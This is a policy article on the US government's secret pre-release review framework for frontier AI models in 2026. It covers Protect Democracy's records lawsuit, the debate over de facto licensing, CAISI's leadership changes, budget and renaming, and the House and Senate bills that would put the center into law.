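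Even less is public about this decision than about Fable. OpenAI agreed to the request, so there was no directive that could leak. There was also no reported jailbreak for outside experts to debate. Published accounts link the request to national security in general, but they include no finding about GPT-5.6 that would explain why it needed two weeks of restricted access when GPT-5.5 had not.

None of these accounts describes a role for CAISI. CAISI may well have tested GPT-5.6, since OpenAI was still working with the center, but OpenAI's system card lists no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. ONCD and OSTP are policy offices and would normally get technical results from someone else. The source could have been CAISI, the NSA or OpenAI.

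David Sacks, who had helped to postpone the executive order in May, publicly objected, warning that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", Axios reported. The White House still went ahead, and by mid-July it was deciding which companies and other organizations could have early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

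### The August framework

The voluntary framework might have replaced these improvised decisions with public rules. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been finished by the August 1 deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people had expected to see the framework. The official said the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified.

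The next day officials went over the framework with a larger group. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules."

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that day's meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would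 take part. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, gave a narrower definition, based on performance in cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. His sources expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. A closed model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might be covered under the definition Axios reported, but not under Ramkumar's. Its developer could not check unless officials had shown it the text.

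That gives the briefed companies an advantage. They can plan a release around the review, while a smaller developer would have to guess whether its model qualifies. The news site Semafor pointed out that a company that had not been briefed would struggle even to decide whether to opt in. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same complaint in September and reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. The White House had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News.

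A voluntary safety pact followed in September, with no stated way to monitor participants' compliance. Outsiders would probably learn of a breach only if someone involved chose to disclose it.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for it. On September 1, it sued ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Its proposed court order would have required the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026).

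It argued that ordinary deadlines were too slow because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release could involve another secret review. The complaint also contrasts the government's secrecy with OpenAI's handling of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on what its models did, and the outside evaluators it invited had published their own. Researchers working on the problem could not tell whether the government's framework tested for it.

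Protect Democracy wrote that it was not suing for classified information, which includes the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. A complete victory would therefore reveal the rules for reviewing models, but not how any model performed. NIST is not a defendant, so the case is also unlikely to make CAISI's unpublished reports public.

By September 15, OSTP had produced 132 pages in its first response, and Marcus found nearly all of them blacked out. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions. On September 15, the two sides also told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of records, including the framework's text.

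The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but on October 30 ONCD declined to produce key documents, The Information reported. ONCD withheld all 30 records the government had found under the narrower request, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government supplied an index describing the records.

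| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified national security information. The government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security," but in August a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified some or all of the text later. The public record doesn't show which. If the text was already classified on August 4, officials should have shown it only to company staff with security clearances.

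The other grounds for withholding the framework are also open to question. Exemption 3 covers material protected by another law, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law is mainly about cyber threat information that companies share with the government, so it is not obvious why it would cover rules written by officials. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, internal deliberations and communications with the president. The White House had said the framework was complete, and courts are usually less willing to treat a finished policy as deliberation. The president's communications may have stronger protection, however.

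The case for withholding the messages about trusted partners is easier to understand. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says it drew the names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Thieves would also want a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model. Neither reason would stop the government from publishing its criteria for choosing partners.

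The draft order is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework. It dates from three days after Trump called off the first signing ceremony and more than a week before he signed the final version. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. The framework does not seem to have become public since.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the whole arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. This view also had support outside the left. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, a writer for the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed the writer's own earlier prediction that the executive order would create an involuntary approval system.

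The administration says companies take part voluntarily. The executive order says its testing provisions must not be read as a license requirement, and the official who spoke to CNBC denied that the government approves releases. The administration is probably describing the order accurately. Just Security argued in June that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

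The Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions also came before the framework existed, so they aren't evidence that it is compulsory. But they show that the government has other powers, since it used export law to impose a literal license requirement on Fable. Executives told the Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. A company that has just watched the government take a competitor's best model off the market has reason to fear punishment for refusing, even without an explicit threat.

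The withheld messages are further evidence of government control. According to the index, they identify partners "cleared" for access to a model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, the day before OpenAI confirmed its restrictions and more than a month before the framework was finished. For about two weeks, the organizations on the approved list were the only customers who could use GPT-5.6, so for everyone else, control over early access differed little from control over the release itself.

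Some cooperation would have happened anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving government testers early access since 2024, when nobody could plausibly have called it licensing. The framework also doesn't seem to have stopped developers from working with other governments, a question Conner raised. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

There seems to be no public example of a developer declining a review, releasing a powerful closed model and suffering no consequences. Such a case would make the claim that the framework is voluntary much easier to believe. For now, "licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Fable, and a reasonable one for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI agreed to limits it plainly disliked. The term is harder to apply to the framework without reading it.

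Developers might be better off in one respect with an actual license, because a licensing law would normally set out the standard the maker of a model like Heron had to meet, the time limit for a decision and how to appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day it lost Fable. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

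## What has become of CAISI since the order?

CAISI still exists, with the mandate Lutnick gave it in 2025 and about as much money as it had before the June order. But it has had no permanent director since July, and in the autumn its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. Some of its worst problems predate the order, so it is hard to say how much damage the order did.

### Three heads in four months

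The Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI in April 2026. He lost the job within days. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that they had not known about his appointment. The Washington Post's sources gave another reason, that Burns had worked for Anthropic while the administration was fighting the company. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, a Chinese-language news story by 张, repeats this second explanation. Both could be true, since officials who learned of the appointment late may have objected to his work for Anthropic.

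*Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, describes a gentler exit, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. If the Post's account is right, the dismissal is worrying for hiring, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them, and Anthropic is one of the largest.

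Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He resigned from CAISI on July 20, about three months after taking over and six weeks after the Journal's story. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

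A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but in April the department had said he would help "ensure America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models", which seems to describe a longer-term role. The order may have contributed to his exit, though CAISI was publishing again by the time he left. In October he became a vice president at CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank.

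Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST on June 30 and also took over CAISI when Fall left. In July the department said it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The job was still vacant on November 8, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and the department does not seem to have filled it since.

Raman may have more influence with Lutnick than a center director would, because he runs all of NIST. But he has much less time for CAISI. A dispute with the White House over one report could easily take up a director's week, and Raman has the rest of the agency to run.

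Little is known about departures below CAISI's leadership. The Associated Press wrote that the center "has experienced departures", but did not say how many people left, who they were or why. The unit's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump's inauguration in 2025 and later joined Anthropic, so the order did not cause her departure. A ban on publishing could drive researchers away, because published work helps them get their next job. But AI companies pay much more than the government, so CAISI would probably have lost some people anyway.

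### How much money does it have?

Several figures for CAISI's budget are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Amount per year | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $10 million | What Congress provided for CAISI in fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | Transformer's figure for CAISI's budget |
| $20 million | What Representative Obernolte's bill would authorize |
| About $80 million | UK AISI's budget, if $10 million is one-eighth of it |
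| Close to $100 million | What Obernolte thinks CAISI needs |

The $10 million is a maximum, so the department can spend less. Goldman reported that Congress approved it in January 2026, along with $55 million for other AI research and measurement at NIST. Transformer's figure may be higher because it includes some of that other money.

The June order did not cause this shortage. A 2024 appropriations bill also included up to $10 million to set up what was then the AI Safety Institute. The unit's work has since expanded to include Chinese models and three more American developers. If a specialist costs the government $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the full $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

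Few people seem to think this is enough. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His view matters because the White House proposes the budget, but Congress would have to provide the money.

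### The new name

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the new term keeps AI's existing legal definition for now, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose an updated one to Congress.

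The center probably adopted the new name between September 17, when it published its GLM-5.3 assessment as CAISI, and October 16, when the incident guidance appeared under the new name. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term by September 30.

The center's new name replaces "AI" with "SI" and puts "innovation" ahead of "standards", perhaps to keep most of the old acronym. There is little reason to think the reordering matters, since the center's duties barely changed.

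### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

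None of these six people works for the Commerce Department. The Force is supposed to deal with AI companies, among many other groups, so it could compete with CAISI as the companies' point of contact. It could also leave technical testing to CAISI and concentrate on policy. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, so it is too early to tell which it will do.

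Clayton's influence grew again in November. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he was to lead ONCD temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as national cyber director. Clayton would replace Cairncross, who had reportedly helped give the June order. If the order is still in force, Clayton or Davies could reconsider it.

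Clayton's two jobs also span the two offices involved in ONCD's spring plan to put a large testing center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The plan was not his, since his confirmation hearing was only in July, but if he likes it, he is in a much better position to pursue it than Cairncross was.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press did not name the White House office that the center's officials were asked to report to. Its sources knew of "ongoing conversations", so the details may not have been settled by November. According to NIST's description, the center is already supposed to coordinate with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, among others. But reporting to an office usually means taking direction from it, which goes beyond sharing information and planning work together.

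Critics of the arrangement fear political pressure on the center's findings. Without falsifying a score, an official could ask the staff to test a favored company's model later, drop an embarrassing benchmark or describe a serious weakness as "moderate". Informal requests would be harder to trace, because there might be no written instruction for Congress or a court to obtain. Officials could also press the center to make Chinese models look worse than they are.

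Some people are more hopeful about the arrangement because they think the center needs powerful allies and could get more money through them. The center normally reaches the president through the director of NIST and then Lutnick. A direct connection could get its results to Wiles or Clayton before they decide whether to restrict a model. If the White House requests $50 million for the center in its next budget, that would suggest the center had gained standing, while another request for $10 million would suggest that the White House mainly wanted control.

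A larger budget would not resolve concerns about CAISI's independence, because a well-funded center can still come under pressure. Outsiders rarely see the results of its tests of American models, so they would also struggle to detect interference in them. Regular reports on a fixed set of benchmarks would make omissions easier to notice.

### Does the government use its results?

According to Mitchell, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the company's earlier safeguards and its new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence against Transformer's verdict in July that CAISI had been "sidelined".

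CAISI apparently helped assess the changes Anthropic made to Fable and Mythos, though others decided to impose the export controls. But the public has only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded, and the company badly wanted its models back on the market. Even a one-page statement from CAISI would have let customers check that account.

Other evidence suggests a smaller role for CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program that would let the government decide which partners can use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Quartz. 张 describes it as a way to coordinate work on software flaws, and says the officially named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. CAISI could still take part through Commerce, its parent department. The same article mistakenly says that Sacks once led CAISI, so its account of the unit calls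 for some caution.

Some in the industry were also considering alternatives. After Anthropic's models returned, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent standards body run by industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Such a body could take over much of CAISI's work on standards, but it would probably still need the government's help to test for biological or cyber dangers that involve classified knowledge.

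### The bills to put it into law

No statute sets out the center's duties, so a commerce secretary could rewrite them or close the center. Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill to change that. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, about two weeks after the Journal's story.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase and promised to work on the number later.

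Under the June text, the center would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That would be its fourth name, and would bring back the acronym CAISI.

The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but it does not appear to protect the publication of its evaluations. A stronger law might require the center to publish an unclassified summary of every completed evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, unless the secretary explained to Congress in writing why it had not. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but Congress would at least know that a report existed.

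Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the center legal status, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. A publication requirement would fit naturally among the safety rules, though Roll Call does not mention one. The fight over state laws could delay a decision on the center's status, which is much less controversial.

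In the Senate, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young have renewed a bill on AI standards. According to FedScoop, it would create a prize competition and a program of testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out new systems, and would build on recommendations from an AI advisory body. The bill could produce more public research on how to test models, but none of the provisions FedScoop describes would stop officials from withholding the center's results.

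Neither bill seems to have become law or reached a floor vote by early December. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, and the House Science Committee's unanimous vote for Obernolte's bill suggests that it would have a good chance of passing the committee again.

### What a Democratic House could do

Democrats won control of the House in November, and Zoe Lofgren of California is expected to become chair of the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026), she said she planned to investigate the administration's changes to federal science and to "restore scientific integrity" at agencies. Her legislative priorities are AI, quantum technology and fusion, though she expects politics to make AI harder to legislate on.

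The main practical change is that Democrats will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. Lutnick would find a subpoena about the June order harder to ignore than Khanna's letter. Lofgren's committee could ask who gave the instruction, what it covered and whether CAISI had finished reports it could not release. The committee could hear the sensitive parts in private. The administration could still resist, as ONCD did when Protect Democracy sued for the voluntary framework, and the models in question might be off the market before a court fight ended.

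Lofgren may also be too busy. Her list already includes canceled energy grants, withheld research money and the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to replace its research office, so a testing center with $10 million a year could easily end up near the bottom.

Democrats could also use the budget to require publication. Lofgren wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", and Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina wants to give the administration less discretion. Congress could replace "up to $10 million" with a fixed sum and require the center to spend part of it on public reports. That would still need the Senate's agreement and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But Congress has to pass spending laws every year, so a short publication clause might have a better chance in one of them than in a separate AI bill.
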